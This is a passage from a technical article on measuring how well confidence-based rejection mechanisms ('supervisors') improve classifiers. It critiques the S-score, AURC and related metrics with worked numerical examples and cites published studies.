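F1 ranks the three pairs in the reverse of the correct order. It is high for the weaker model because that model makes so many errors that most rejections catch one. It is low for the retrained model because retraining removed the errors that were easy to catch. The same 30 errors still get through, but they are now 30 out of 50 errors.

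*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proves something similar about a measure that averages another version of F1 over all thresholds. Even with a perfect confidence score, the measure peaks when the model's accuracy is about 56% and falls as accuracy rises further.

Separate measures still help show what is wrong with a pair. The weaker model's supervisor detects errors as well as the original one, so a team disappointed by the 82% should work on the model first. If recall were no higher than the false-alarm rate, the supervisor would do no better than random rejection, and the team would need a different confidence score. Recall and false-alarm rates also give a fair comparison of two supervisors attached to the same model, because both face the same errors.

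### Supervised performance

Weiss and Tonella's alternative is to take whatever measure the team already uses for the model and compute it on accepted inputs only. If obj(*I*) is the model's performance on a test set *I*, *u*(*i*) is the uncertainty of its prediction for input *i*, and *t* is the threshold, then

supervised performance = obj({*i* in *I* : *u*(*i*) < *t*}).

For a classifier, obj is usually accuracy. For a model that predicts numbers, it can be the mean squared error, which needs no tolerance. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) expresses this measure as an average loss over accepted inputs, which works for any loss.

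Plain accuracy can be a poor choice when one class is rare. Suppose a supervisor accepts 850 scans, 830 from healthy patients and 20 from patients with a disease. The model is right about all the healthy patients but only 10 of the ill ones. Supervised accuracy is 840 out of 850, or 98.8%, although the model missed half of the accepted cases of disease. Traub and colleagues mention a common remedy, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class and would be 75% here.

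*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) sets a stricter test. Among accepted predictions, accuracy has to reach a chosen level, such as 95%, for each class the model predicts and for each true class. The predictions on the scans meet the first condition, since "healthy" is right 98.8% of the time and "ill" is always right. They fail the second because accuracy among the ill patients is too low. According to the paper, a supervisor that rejects everything would meet both conditions.

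For the same reason, Weiss and Tonella insist on reporting supervised performance together with the acceptance rate. A very strict threshold also leaves few inputs on which to measure performance. If a supervisor accepts 20 of 1,000 test inputs, one error changes supervised accuracy by 5 percentage points.

### The S-score

Two numbers are awkward when a team wants to rank many supervisors, so Weiss and Tonella combine them. Let *P* be the supervised performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and *A* the acceptance rate. The S-score is

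*S*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × *P* × *A* ÷ (β² × *P* + *A*).

The number β sets how much *A* counts relative to *P*. When β is 0, the score is *P*, and as β grows, the score approaches *A*. When β is 1, *P* and *A* count equally and the score is their harmonic mean, 2*PA* ÷ (*P* + *A*). In the running example, *P* = 0.965 and *A* = 0.85, so *S*<sub>1</sub> is 0.904.

Accuracy is already on a scale from 0 to 1, but other measures need rescaling:

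*P* = (supervised performance − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound).

For errors, where lower is better, *P* is the distance from the worst value divided by the distance between the worst and best values. Weiss and Tonella's first version (2021) divided by the upper bound alone, so a perfect result scored 1 only if the lower bound was 0. The 2022 version corrects this.

Mean squared error has no natural worst value, so Weiss and Tonella say engineers have to estimate the bounds from data, independently of the model and supervisor being tested. The choice of bounds can decide the outcome. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 4 on all inputs and 2 on the 80% that its supervisor accepts, and the best possible value is 0.

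| Worst value | *S*<sub>1</sub> without a supervisor | *S*<sub>1</sub> with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Adding the supervisor improves the score if the worst value is 10. If the worst value is 100, both errors are tiny by comparison, so the score mostly reflects how many inputs the supervisor rejects. All four of Weiss and Tonella's case studies were classification tasks, so their experiments don't show how well the rescaling works in practice.

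### No supervisor and a perfect one get the same score

Another problem with the S-score is that, with ordinary accuracy, a model gets the same *S*<sub>1</sub> with no supervisor as with a perfect one. If the model has accuracy *a*, the system without a supervisor accepts everything, so *P* = *a* and *A* = 1. A perfect supervisor rejects exactly the errors, so *P* = 1 and *A* = *a*. Swapping *P* and *A* doesn't change *S*<sub>1</sub>, so both systems score 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*).

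| | *P* | *A* | *S*<sub>0.5</sub> | *S*<sub>1</sub> | *S*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Running example | 0.965 | 0.850 | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.871 |
| Perfect supervisor | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.978 | 0.947 | 0.918 |

By *S*<sub>1</sub>, the supervisor in the running example is worse than nothing, even though it removes 70% of the errors.

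This might seem like a matter of priorities, since some systems do need answers more than they need accuracy. But a perfect supervisor doesn't withhold any right answers. Filipe Condessa, José Bioucas-Dias and Jelena Kovačević, in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, use the same costs as Chow's rule, 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, with *d* between 0 and 1. They then identify three cases in which one supervisor is better than another on the same model whatever *d* is:

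- Both reject equally many inputs, and one accepts more right predictions.
- Both accept equally many right predictions, and one rejects more inputs.
- Both accept equally many wrong predictions, and one rejects fewer inputs.

All three are instances of the rule that one supervisor is at least as good as another at every *d* if it accepts at least as many right predictions and no more wrong ones. The perfect supervisor accepts the same 900 right predictions as a system without a supervisor, and none of the 100 wrong ones. The perfect supervisor is therefore better unless a rejection is as bad as an error, so the tie is a flaw in *S*<sub>1</sub>.

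A perfect supervisor doesn't even get the highest score. Suppose the confidence score ranks every right prediction above every wrong one, and the threshold moves down from the point where it separates them exactly. Each further input the supervisor accepts is an error, so the share of inputs that are both right and accepted stays at *a*, and

*S*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × *a* ÷ (β² × *a* ÷ *A* + *A*).

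The denominator is smallest, and the score highest, when *A* = β√*a*. For β = 1 and *a* = 0.9, this is an acceptance rate of 94.9%, with a score of 0.949. The supervisor then accepts about 49 of the 100 errors. For β = 1, the share of errors accepted at the highest score is √*a* ÷ (1 + √*a*), which is close to half for any reasonably accurate model.

A smaller β fixes both problems. The perfect supervisor beats accepting everything only if β is below 1, and it has the highest possible score only if β is at most √*a*, or 0.949 in the example. If β is at least 1 ÷ √*a*, or 1.054, no supervisor can beat accepting everything.

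If a system accepts every input, rejecting a small batch raises *S*<sub>1</sub> only if the share of correct predictions in that batch is below *a*(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy, the limit is 9%, so more than nine in ten of the rejected predictions must be wrong. The limit is never above 25%, and few real supervisors are that precise. With β = 0.5, the limit is *a*(1 − *a*/4), which is about 70% at the same accuracy and much easier to meet.

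### Checking the published scores

Weiss and Tonella's comparison of 15 combinations of network and score contains this pattern. Their table gives no S-score for a model without a supervisor, but it follows from the accuracy. The next table uses their corrupted digits, with a single network and the highest softmax value as the confidence score. The 1% and 10% are the false-alarm rates they aimed for on normal data. The acceptance rates, accuracies and *S*<sub>1</sub> values with a supervisor are theirs, and the other figures are calculated from them.

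| | No supervisor | 1% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 82% | 49% |
| Supervised accuracy | 76% | 85% | 96% |
| Missed errors, share of all inputs | 24% | 12% | 2% |
| *S*<sub>1</sub> | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| *S*<sub>0.5</sub> | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The stricter supervisor removes more than 90% of the errors but has by far the lowest *S*<sub>1</sub> score. Most of the other combinations scored around 0.65 on these images at the 10% target, and the best, an ensemble with vote disagreement, scored 0.76. Without a supervisor, the same ensemble would have scored 0.85.

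At the 10% target, every supervised model in the table has a lower *S*<sub>1</sub> than the same model would have without its supervisor, on every dataset, not just the corrupted digits. At the 1% target the two scores are usually close, and on corrupted ImageNet photographs the supervised models score slightly higher, at up to 0.69 compared with 0.67.

Weiss and Tonella nevertheless advise engineers to use a supervisor because it is "always effective". Their evidence is that supervised accuracy improved, which the S-scores don't contradict. But a team that looked only at *S*<sub>1</sub> in the same table would conclude that it should remove the supervisor.

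The costs in Condessa and colleagues' analysis give a more sensible answer. The stricter of two thresholds is better if *d*, the cost of a rejection relative to an error, is below the share of the additional rejections that are errors. On the corrupted digits, about 65% of the inputs rejected at the 1% target were errors, as were about 31% of the further inputs rejected at the stricter 10% target. The 10% target is therefore best if *d* is below 31%, and the 1% target is best if *d* is between 31% and 65%. Using no supervisor gives the highest *S*<sub>1</sub> but is best only if *d* is above 65%.

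### Rankings that used the S-score

*S*<sub>1</sub> is therefore a bad guide to whether a system needs a supervisor and how strict the threshold should be. It is more reliable for ranking supervisors against each other, because it always rises when either *P* or *A* rises and the other stays the same. For example, on normal CIFAR-10 photographs at the 10% target, all four ensemble scores accepted 83% of images, so their order by *S*<sub>1</sub> matches their order by supervised accuracy, apart from differences too small to show in the rounded figures.

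The rankings are doubtful where acceptance rates differ a lot. On corrupted digits, they ranged from 42% to 65%:

| Ensemble score | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate | Missed errors, share of all inputs | *S*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote disagreement | 91% | 65% | 5.9% | 0.76 |
| Mean softmax | 96% | 46% | 1.8% | 0.63 |
| Mutual information | 98% | 42% | 0.8% | 0.59 |

Mutual information had the highest supervised accuracy of the 15 combinations and the lowest *S*<sub>1</sub>. Vote disagreement had the highest *S*<sub>1</sub>, although it let through about three times as many errors as mean softmax and seven times as many as mutual information.

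Vote disagreement can still be the better choice. For every 100 images, it let through about 4 more errors than mean softmax but sent 19 fewer images to the fallback, so it is better if a rejection is more than about a fifth as bad as an error. The calculation for normal traffic signs gives a similar figure. Vote disagreement would suit a photo-labelling service, where a person can sort out a rejected picture and a wrong label does little harm. For a program that reads medical scans, an error could easily be a hundred times as bad as a second look, and mean softmax would be the better choice.

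Changing β helps only partly, because vote disagreement still scores higher than mean softmax on these images unless β is below about 0.3. A team using the S-score should choose β before it sees the results, check that a perfect supervisor would score higher than no supervisor, and publish *P* and *A* so that others can apply a different weight.

### Measures that answer a more specific question

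Several other measures work at a single threshold, and each suits a different question.

| Measure | Question | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised accuracy at a fixed acceptance rate | If the fallback can take a certain share of inputs, how reliable are the other answers? | 96.5% at 85% |
| Acceptance rate at a fixed error rate | If errors among accepted predictions must stay below a limit, how much can the model handle? | 85% at 3.5% |
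| Missed errors per input | Out of everything that arrives, how many errors get through? | 3% |
| Classification quality | How often does the pair accept a right prediction or reject a wrong one? | 89% |
| Rejection quality | How many times more likely is the supervisor to reject a wrong prediction than a right one? | 7.9 |

#### Fixing the acceptance rate or the error rate

Supervisors are easiest to compare at the same acceptance rate. If two supervisors accept the same number of inputs, the one with higher supervised accuracy accepts more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones, so it is better at any *d* below 1. This holds even if they supervise different models.

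The result depends on the chosen acceptance rate, since one supervisor can be better at 90% and another at 70%. The rate should therefore be based on how much work the fallback can handle. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific reasoning, reports the error rate at acceptance rates of 80% and 90%, and Traub and colleagues mention 70% as an example from earlier work.

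The reverse approach fixes the error rate and compares acceptance rates. Both approaches look for the best trade-off between errors and acceptance, and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* describes the two goals as equivalent. However, the approaches can rank two supervisors differently if each supervisor is better over a different range.

Fixing the error rate suits a team that has promised to keep it under a limit, but a higher acceptance rate isn't always better. Suppose two supervisors both have a selective risk of 3.5%, and one accepts 850 inputs while the other accepts 600. The first lets through about 30 errors and the second 21. Accepting the extra 250 inputs is worthwhile only if a rejection does more than 3.5% as much harm as an error. That is true in most systems, though perhaps not where a single error could kill someone and a rejection takes a minute of a doctor's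 time.

#### Counting missed errors per input

Traub and colleagues call missed errors as a share of all inputs "generalized risk" and explain how it differs from selective risk. In the running example, a patient whose scan the supervisor has accepted faces a 3.5% chance that the result is wrong, which is the selective risk. The generalized risk is the chance, before the supervisor decides whether to accept a scan, that it will end as an undetected error, which is 3%.

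The two measures can rank supervisors differently by safety. A supervisor that accepts half of all inputs with a selective risk of 4% has a higher selective risk than the one in the running example, but its missed errors are only 2% of all inputs because it accepts so few. The share of missed errors is the relevant figure for a hospital that counts undetected errors per year. It also extends to errors of different sizes if we add up the losses on accepted inputs and divide by the number of all inputs.

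A stricter threshold never increases missed errors per input, because rejecting a prediction either removes an error or leaves the count unchanged. It can increase selective risk, as it does when the threshold passes an inversion zone. The disadvantage of measuring missed errors per input is that the number falls even when the supervisor rejects predictions at random. Khokhar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who want fewer errors focus first on recall and then make sure that a high enough share of the rejected predictions were wrong.

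#### Classification quality and rejection quality

Condessa and colleagues designed two measures that reach their best value for a perfect supervisor. Classification quality, *Q*, is the share of inputs on which the pair accepted a right prediction or rejected a wrong one. In the running example, it is (820 + 70) ÷ 1,000, or 89%. It is 90% without a supervisor and 100% with a perfect one, so it avoids the tie in *S*<sub>1</sub>.

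Their companion paper, *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), points out that a system with a classification quality of 89% makes as many correct decisions as a model without a supervisor that is right 89% of the time. But that model would let through 110 errors, whereas the system in the running example lets through 30 and needlessly rejects 80 right answers.

The paper also claims that *Q* allows a direct comparison of systems that reject different shares of inputs, but *Q* does this only by assuming a cost for rejection. Condessa and colleagues' formulas show that, for a given model, the supervisor with the higher *Q* has the lower total cost when *d* is exactly one half. Rejecting a prediction therefore tends to raise *Q* when the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. On the corrupted digits, *Q* is 0.76 without a supervisor, 0.81 at the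 looser threshold and 0.69 at the stricter one, so the looser threshold scores best. *Q* is the wrong measure for choosing between these thresholds if errors cost ten times as much as rejections.

Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to right predictions among the rejected inputs, divided by the same ratio among all inputs. In the running example it is (70 ÷ 80) ÷ (100 ÷ 900), or about 7.9. It also equals recall divided by the false-alarm rate. Random rejection gives 1 on average. The measure shows how well the supervisor picks out errors but not whether it picks out enough of them. A supervisor that rejected a single wrong prediction and accepted the other 999 would have an infinite rejection quality. Condessa and colleagues give the example of a system that rejects 20% of inputs and has a rejection quality of 3.67, yet 37.5% of the predictions it accepts are wrong.

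They wanted measures for a single threshold partly because some supervisors can't easily be tested at many thresholds. If a model has a built-in reject option, engineers may have to retrain it for each rejection rate. One of the systems they tested assigned every pixel of an aerial image to one of 16 types of land cover, taking neighbouring pixels into account, and they had to repeat the whole computation for each new rejection rate.

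### Three numbers that determine the rest

Condessa and colleagues prove that supervised accuracy, classification quality and the rejected share together determine what share of all inputs falls into each of the four outcomes. Three more familiar numbers also determine these shares: the model's accuracy without a supervisor, the acceptance rate and supervised accuracy. In the running example, the three numbers are 90%, 85% and 96.5%. Multiplying the last two gives 82%, the share of inputs that the model gets right and the supervisor accepts. Subtracting this from the 85% accepted leaves 3% that are missed errors, and subtracting it from the 90% the model gets right leaves 8% that are false alarms. The remaining 7% are errors the supervisor caught.

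A paper that gives these three numbers and the size of its test set lets readers calculate every measure of overall accuracy, errors and rejections described here, with whatever weights they prefer. An S-score alone isn't enough for this. A system that accepts 96.5% of inputs with a supervised accuracy of 85% has the same *S*<sub>1</sub> as the running example, 0.904, but its missed errors are 14.5% of all inputs instead of 3%.

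## Measuring a supervised model across all thresholds

Researchers who develop confidence scores usually have no particular system or acceptance rate in mind, so they move the threshold from its strictest setting to its loosest and average the results. They disagree about what to average, and the choice can change which method ranks first.

### A curve from ten predictions

Suppose ten test predictions are sorted from most to least confident, and the third, eighth and tenth are wrong. The strictest useful threshold accepts only the first prediction. With each row of the table, the threshold drops just enough to accept one more.

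| Accepted | Latest prediction | Errors so far | Selective risk | Missed errors, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 1 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | Right | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | Wrong | 2 | 25.0% | 20% |
| 9 | Right | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
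| 10 | Wrong | 3 | 30.0% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against the acceptance rate, or coverage. Some papers instead plot supervised accuracy against the rejection rate, which gives the same curve with both axes reversed.

The curve jumps at each error and falls as correct predictions follow. A supervisor that accepts only three of these predictions has a higher error rate (33.3%) than a system that accepts all ten (30%). Real curves fluctuate just as much at strict thresholds, where the selective risk is calculated from only a few predictions.

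### Four ways to summarise the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the ten selective risks, which here is 0.187. It is the most widely used summary, and lower is better. It depends on how often the model is right and how well the score ranks the predictions.

Sarkar and colleagues provide an example of this mixture in their tests of supervisors for models that write captions for photographs. With one captioning model, their improved score lowered AURC from 0.136 to 0.109. With a newer captioning model, the plain score already achieved 0.102, and they attribute such gains to better captions. A reader who saw only 0.102 and 0.109 might have credited the plain score instead of the newer captioning model.

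Three other measures try to isolate the ranking:

- Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. If the three errors were in the last three places, AURC would be 0.065, so the excess is 0.122.
- Normalised AURC divides the excess by its expected value for random scores. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate, here 0.300, so the result is 0.122 ÷ (0.300 − 0.065), or 0.52. A perfect ranking gets 0, and random scores get 1 on average.
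- The failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven right and three wrong predictions form 21 pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in 15 of them, so the failure AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Excess AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of the model's accuracy. On a long list, a perfect ranking has an AURC of (1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*, where *a* is the accuracy. Random scores therefore have an excess AURC of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.095 for a model with 90% accuracy and 0.25 for one with 70%. The more accurate model's ranking appears much better, even though both rankings are random. Normalised AURC corrects this fault.

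The failure AUROC has the opposite limitation. A model that is right 60% of the time gets the maximum value of 1 if its errors all have the lowest scores, even though it would be wrong 40% of the time if every answer were accepted. The failure AUROC is useful for comparing different scores for the same model, but not for determining which of two models makes fewer errors.

### How AURC weights errors

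Once an error enters the accepted set, it stays there as the threshold falls. An error at rank *j* of *n* predictions therefore adds 1/*j* to the selective risk when the supervisor accepts *j* predictions, 1/(*j* + 1) when it accepts one more, and so on. Its total contribution to AURC is

(1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*k*=*j*…*n*</sub> 1/*k*.

With 20 predictions, an error in first place contributes 72 times as much as an error in last place.

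Traub and colleagues argue that this weighting makes AURC unsuitable for comparing methods. In their view, an overall measure should improve whenever accuracy or the ranking improves and the other stays the same. AURC doesn't always do so. They demonstrate this with lists of 20 predictions, but ten are enough:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
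| Failure AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.256 |

Model A is right more often, and its score separates right from wrong predictions slightly better, yet model B has a much better AURC. Model B has the lower selective risk only when the supervisor accepts three predictions or fewer. The models tie at four or five, and model A is better at six or more. But model A's first prediction is wrong, so its curve starts at 100%, and that one error accounts for about 90% of its AURC.

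This happens because selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted predictions. If the strictest threshold accepts one prediction and it is wrong, the risk is 100%, while the same error at the loosest threshold, which accepts ten, gives a risk of 10%. AURC weights both thresholds equally in its average.

### Averaging missed errors instead

Traub and colleagues propose averaging generalized risk, which is missed errors as a share of all inputs. They call this average AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk coverage curve. For the original ten predictions, it is the average of the last column in the first table, 12% or 0.12. It is 0.13 for model A and 0.19 for model B, so the better model now ranks first.

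An error at rank *j* is accepted at *n* − *j* + 1 of the *n* thresholds and adds 1/*n* each time, so it contributes (*n* − *j* + 1)/*n*² to AUGRC. (The paper's appendix gives *n* − *j* − 1, but the sum it describes comes to *n* − *j* + 1.) With 20 predictions, an error at rank 1 contributes 20 times as much as one at rank 20.

The ratio between the first and last weights grows with the length of the list, so it helps to compare each weight with the average. On a long list, if a share *s* of the predictions are more confident than an error, that error's weight is −ln *s* times the average in AURC and 2(1 − *s*) times the average in AUGRC.

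| Share of predictions more confident than the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A good confidence score ranks most errors near the bottom, so AURC can depend heavily on the few errors it ranks near the top. An error with only 1% of predictions ranked above it adds as much to AURC as about 90 errors with 95% ranked above them, and as much to AUGRC as about 20 of those errors.

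#### Where the formula comes from

AUGRC has a simple relation to accuracy and the failure AUROC. Draw two inputs at random, and use the confidence score of the first as the threshold. The average share of missed errors over all thresholds is then the probability that the model is wrong on the second input and gives it a higher score than the first. This can happen in two ways:

1. The model is wrong on both inputs, which has probability (1 − acc)². Neither input is more likely to have the higher score, so this case contributes ½(1 − acc)².
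2. The model is right on the first input and wrong on the second, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The wrong prediction has the higher score with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random inputs are both errors, or that only one is an error and it scores higher than the other. But that probability is twice the AUGRC, because the two inputs can be drawn in either order.

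With an accuracy of 0.9 and a failure AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1² = 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014. The system therefore misses an average of 14 errors per 1,000 inputs across all acceptance rates. Random scores would give 0.05, or 50 missed errors, and a perfect ranking would give 0.005, or 5. Even a perfect ranking misses some errors when the threshold accepts more than 90% of inputs, because only 90% of the predictions are correct.

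For the original ten predictions, the formula gives 0.105 and the table gives 0.12, because the formula describes a continuous curve while the table averages ten steps. The difference is (1 − acc)/(2*n*), which is negligible on a test set of thousands.

The formula implies that AUGRC always ranks two scores for the same model in the same order as the failure AUROC, because accuracy is the same for both. The rankings can differ only when the scores belong to models with different accuracy.

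When they do differ, AUGRC also determines how much accuracy counts relative to ranking. If accuracy and failure AUROC are both 0.9, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC about as much as raising failure AUROC by two. This is because AUGRC weights every acceptance rate from 0 to 100% equally, a choice not based on the needs of any particular application. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over a narrower range when a team knows that some acceptance rates are irrelevant.

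AUGRC also has the advantage of working with any confidence score, including one from a separate model. It can use losses other than right or wrong, whereas the failure AUROC requires each prediction to be one or the other. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, requires confidence scores to be probabilities and penalises poor calibration even when the scores rank the predictions perfectly.

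### How much the choice changes in practice

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using the setup from Jaeger and colleagues' 2023 comparison. The images included house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The scores included the highest softmax value, entropy, several scores based on Monte Carlo dropout and several based on Deep Gamblers, the training method with a built-in reject option.

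To check that their rankings didn't depend on a few test images, they created 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, each time drawing as many images as the original set contains, at random and with repetition. They ranked the 13 scores on each sample and averaged the ranks. The top three under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC on five of the six datasets. Significance tests indicated that both rankings were stable, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences.

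Part of the change comes from differences in training, though. For this comparison, they chose some training settings, such as whether to use dropout, separately for each metric, so the two rankings sometimes compared differently trained models. Their appendix also ranks the scores on the full test sets with the same settings for both metrics. There, the same three scores lead under both metrics on four of the six datasets, all except CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. The choice of metric clearly matters, but "five out of six" probably overstates how often it would change a team's shortlist.

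The clearest case of failure AUROC and AURC ranking methods differently is on CIFAR-10. One method used the reject output of a Deep Gamblers network as its score, and the other used predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. The Deep Gamblers method had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC, but the dropout method had a better AURC.

The Deep Gamblers network made 446 errors on the test set. Four of them were among its most confident 27% of predictions, and each caused a visible peak at the low-coverage end of the risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of both methods and found that the images were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label. AURC therefore gave the most weight to the Deep Gamblers errors that were least likely to reflect a flaw in the network.

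The practical difference between the two methods was small. Averaged over five training runs, AUGRC was 0.0044 for the Deep Gamblers score and 0.0047 for dropout, a gap of about one missed error per 3,000 inputs.

### The case for weighting confident errors heavily

Many researchers still use AURC. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to train language models in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They consider its emphasis on confident answers sensible because those answers are likely to remain accepted as the threshold rises. An error in a confident answer therefore affects results at more thresholds than an error in a low-confidence one.

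This supports giving confident errors more weight, but AUGRC also does that, by weighting each error in proportion to the number of thresholds at which the supervisor accepts it. AURC gives confident errors additional weight because it divides by the number of accepted predictions, and that additional weight needs a separate justification.

A better argument is that selective risk is the error rate faced by people who use the accepted outputs. If a strict supervisor accepts predictions for 100 of 1,000 scans and 10 of those predictions are wrong, a doctor who reads only the accepted results gets one wrong result in ten, although missed errors are only 1% of all scans. Confident errors may also do more harm, because people are less likely to check an answer given with 99% confidence.

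The argument is strongest for systems that run at strict thresholds. On a list of 10,000 predictions, about three quarters of the AURC weight of an error ranked first comes from thresholds that accept less than a tenth of the inputs. Few teams would deploy a supervisor that rejects more than nine predictions in ten, and those that would can measure selective risk at their own acceptance rate or average it over a suitable range.

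AURC and AUGRC can rank two systems differently only if the systems' risk-coverage curves cross. A system with lower selective risk at every acceptance rate also misses fewer errors at every rate, so both averages favour it. Plotting the curves shows whether the choice of metric can matter. If the curves cross, the plot also shows which system is better over the range of acceptance rates the team will use.

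### AURC on small test sets

A test set is a sample, so its AURC is an estimate of the value the system would have on unlimited data. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, define that value and study how to estimate it. They show that it is a weighted error rate that gives each input the weight −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of all possible inputs with a confidence score no higher than its own. The weights rise with confidence and average 1, so errors on the most confident predictions count more than they do in the ordinary error rate, and other errors count less.

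Nobody knows *G* exactly, but its value can be estimated from an input's rank *r* in the test set, counting from the least confident. Zhou and colleagues derive two estimates of the weight:

- *H*<sub>*n*</sub> − *H*<sub>*n*−*r*</sub>, where *H*<sub>*n*</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. This gives the usual AURC, the average of the selective risks.
- −ln(1 − *r*/(*n* + 1)), which is always slightly lower.

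The two estimates of AURC for the original ten predictions are 0.187 and 0.171. Both are generally biased, meaning that the average of either one over many test sets of the same size would differ from the true value. The bias disappears as the test set grows, and large test sets are practical because most of the computing time goes to sorting the predictions.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, used a smaller dataset of 917 images of cervical cells, which they classified as normal or abnormal. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the images, testing on the remaining fifth and repeating this until every image had been in a test set. They compared a single network with an average of two networks.

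| | Single network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| AURC, average of the five test sets | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, all predictions pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Acceptance rate before the first error, pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but AURC was lower for the pair in all five test sets, by half on average. Albzour and Lam conclude that the pair ranks its predictions much better, but warn that five overlapping rounds of training provide little evidence for a significance test. AURC also counts all errors equally, and the pair missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network.

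A few images strongly affect these figures. The single network made 31 errors, and the most confident of them accounts for about a quarter of its pooled AURC. If the most confident of the pair's 917 predictions had been wrong, or if that image had been mislabeled, the pair's pooled AURC would have risen from 0.002 to about 0.010, making the pair look worse than the single network. The pair's AUGRC would have risen by only about 0.001.

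AURC also depends on how it is calculated. Pooling raised the single network's AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0072, partly because it merged confidence scores that Albzour and Lam had adjusted separately in each round. They also calculate the area with straight lines between the points and divide it by the width of the curve, which would give 0.191 instead of 0.187 for the original ten predictions. Many papers also multiply AURC by 1,000. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the test set, the loss and the formula are the same.

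### Two scores and two thresholds

All these curves use a single confidence score. Li and colleagues' joint measures for mixed test sets, DS-F1 and DS-AURC (DS stands for "double scoring"), use one score to detect likely errors and another to detect unfamiliar inputs. The supervisor accepts a prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds, and every accepted unfamiliar input counts as an error.

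The difficulty is that there is no longer a single curve. Suppose a test set contains ten familiar and five unfamiliar inputs. Two pairs of thresholds might each accept six of the familiar inputs but have very different results otherwise:

| | Strict on confidence, lenient on unfamiliarity | Lenient on confidence, strict on unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs accepted, prediction right | 6 | 5 |
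| Familiar inputs accepted, prediction wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | 3 | 0 |
| Selective risk | 3/9 = 33% | 1/6 = 17% |
| F1 | 0.632 | 0.625 |

DS-AURC takes the lowest selective risk available at each acceptance rate on familiar inputs and averages these minimums over all rates. Here, the lowest selective risk at an acceptance rate of 60% is 17%.

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. The goal in this F1 is to accept right predictions, unlike the version in the previous section, which measured how well a supervisor detects errors. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the share of familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. In the example, the pair with the higher selective risk has a slightly higher F1 because it accepts one more right prediction.

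On familiar inputs alone, this F1 avoids the tie in *S*<sub>1</sub>. For a model with 90% accuracy, a perfect supervisor scores 0.947 and a system without a supervisor scores 0.9.

The second score can help a lot even if it is poor by itself. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on a mix of CIFAR-100 images and images very unlike them. The highest softmax value alone had an AURC of 0.368, and Gram, a score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, had 0.549. Together they had a DS-AURC of 0.313. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, adding Gram lowered the figure only from 0.203 to 0.201.

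#### Why the best pair is optimistic

Setting one threshold so low that it accepts everything turns a double-scoring supervisor into an ordinary one. The best pair of thresholds therefore can't do worse than the best single threshold, and Li and colleagues prove that DS-F1 is never below the ordinary F1 and DS-AURC never above the ordinary AURC. An improvement on these metrics is partly a result of how they work, so only its size is informative.

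The search also uses the correct answers for the test inputs, so it finds the thresholds that happened to work best on those inputs. With two thresholds, many more combinations could do well by luck. An engineer has to choose the thresholds before seeing the inputs, and any unfamiliar inputs may be of a new kind.

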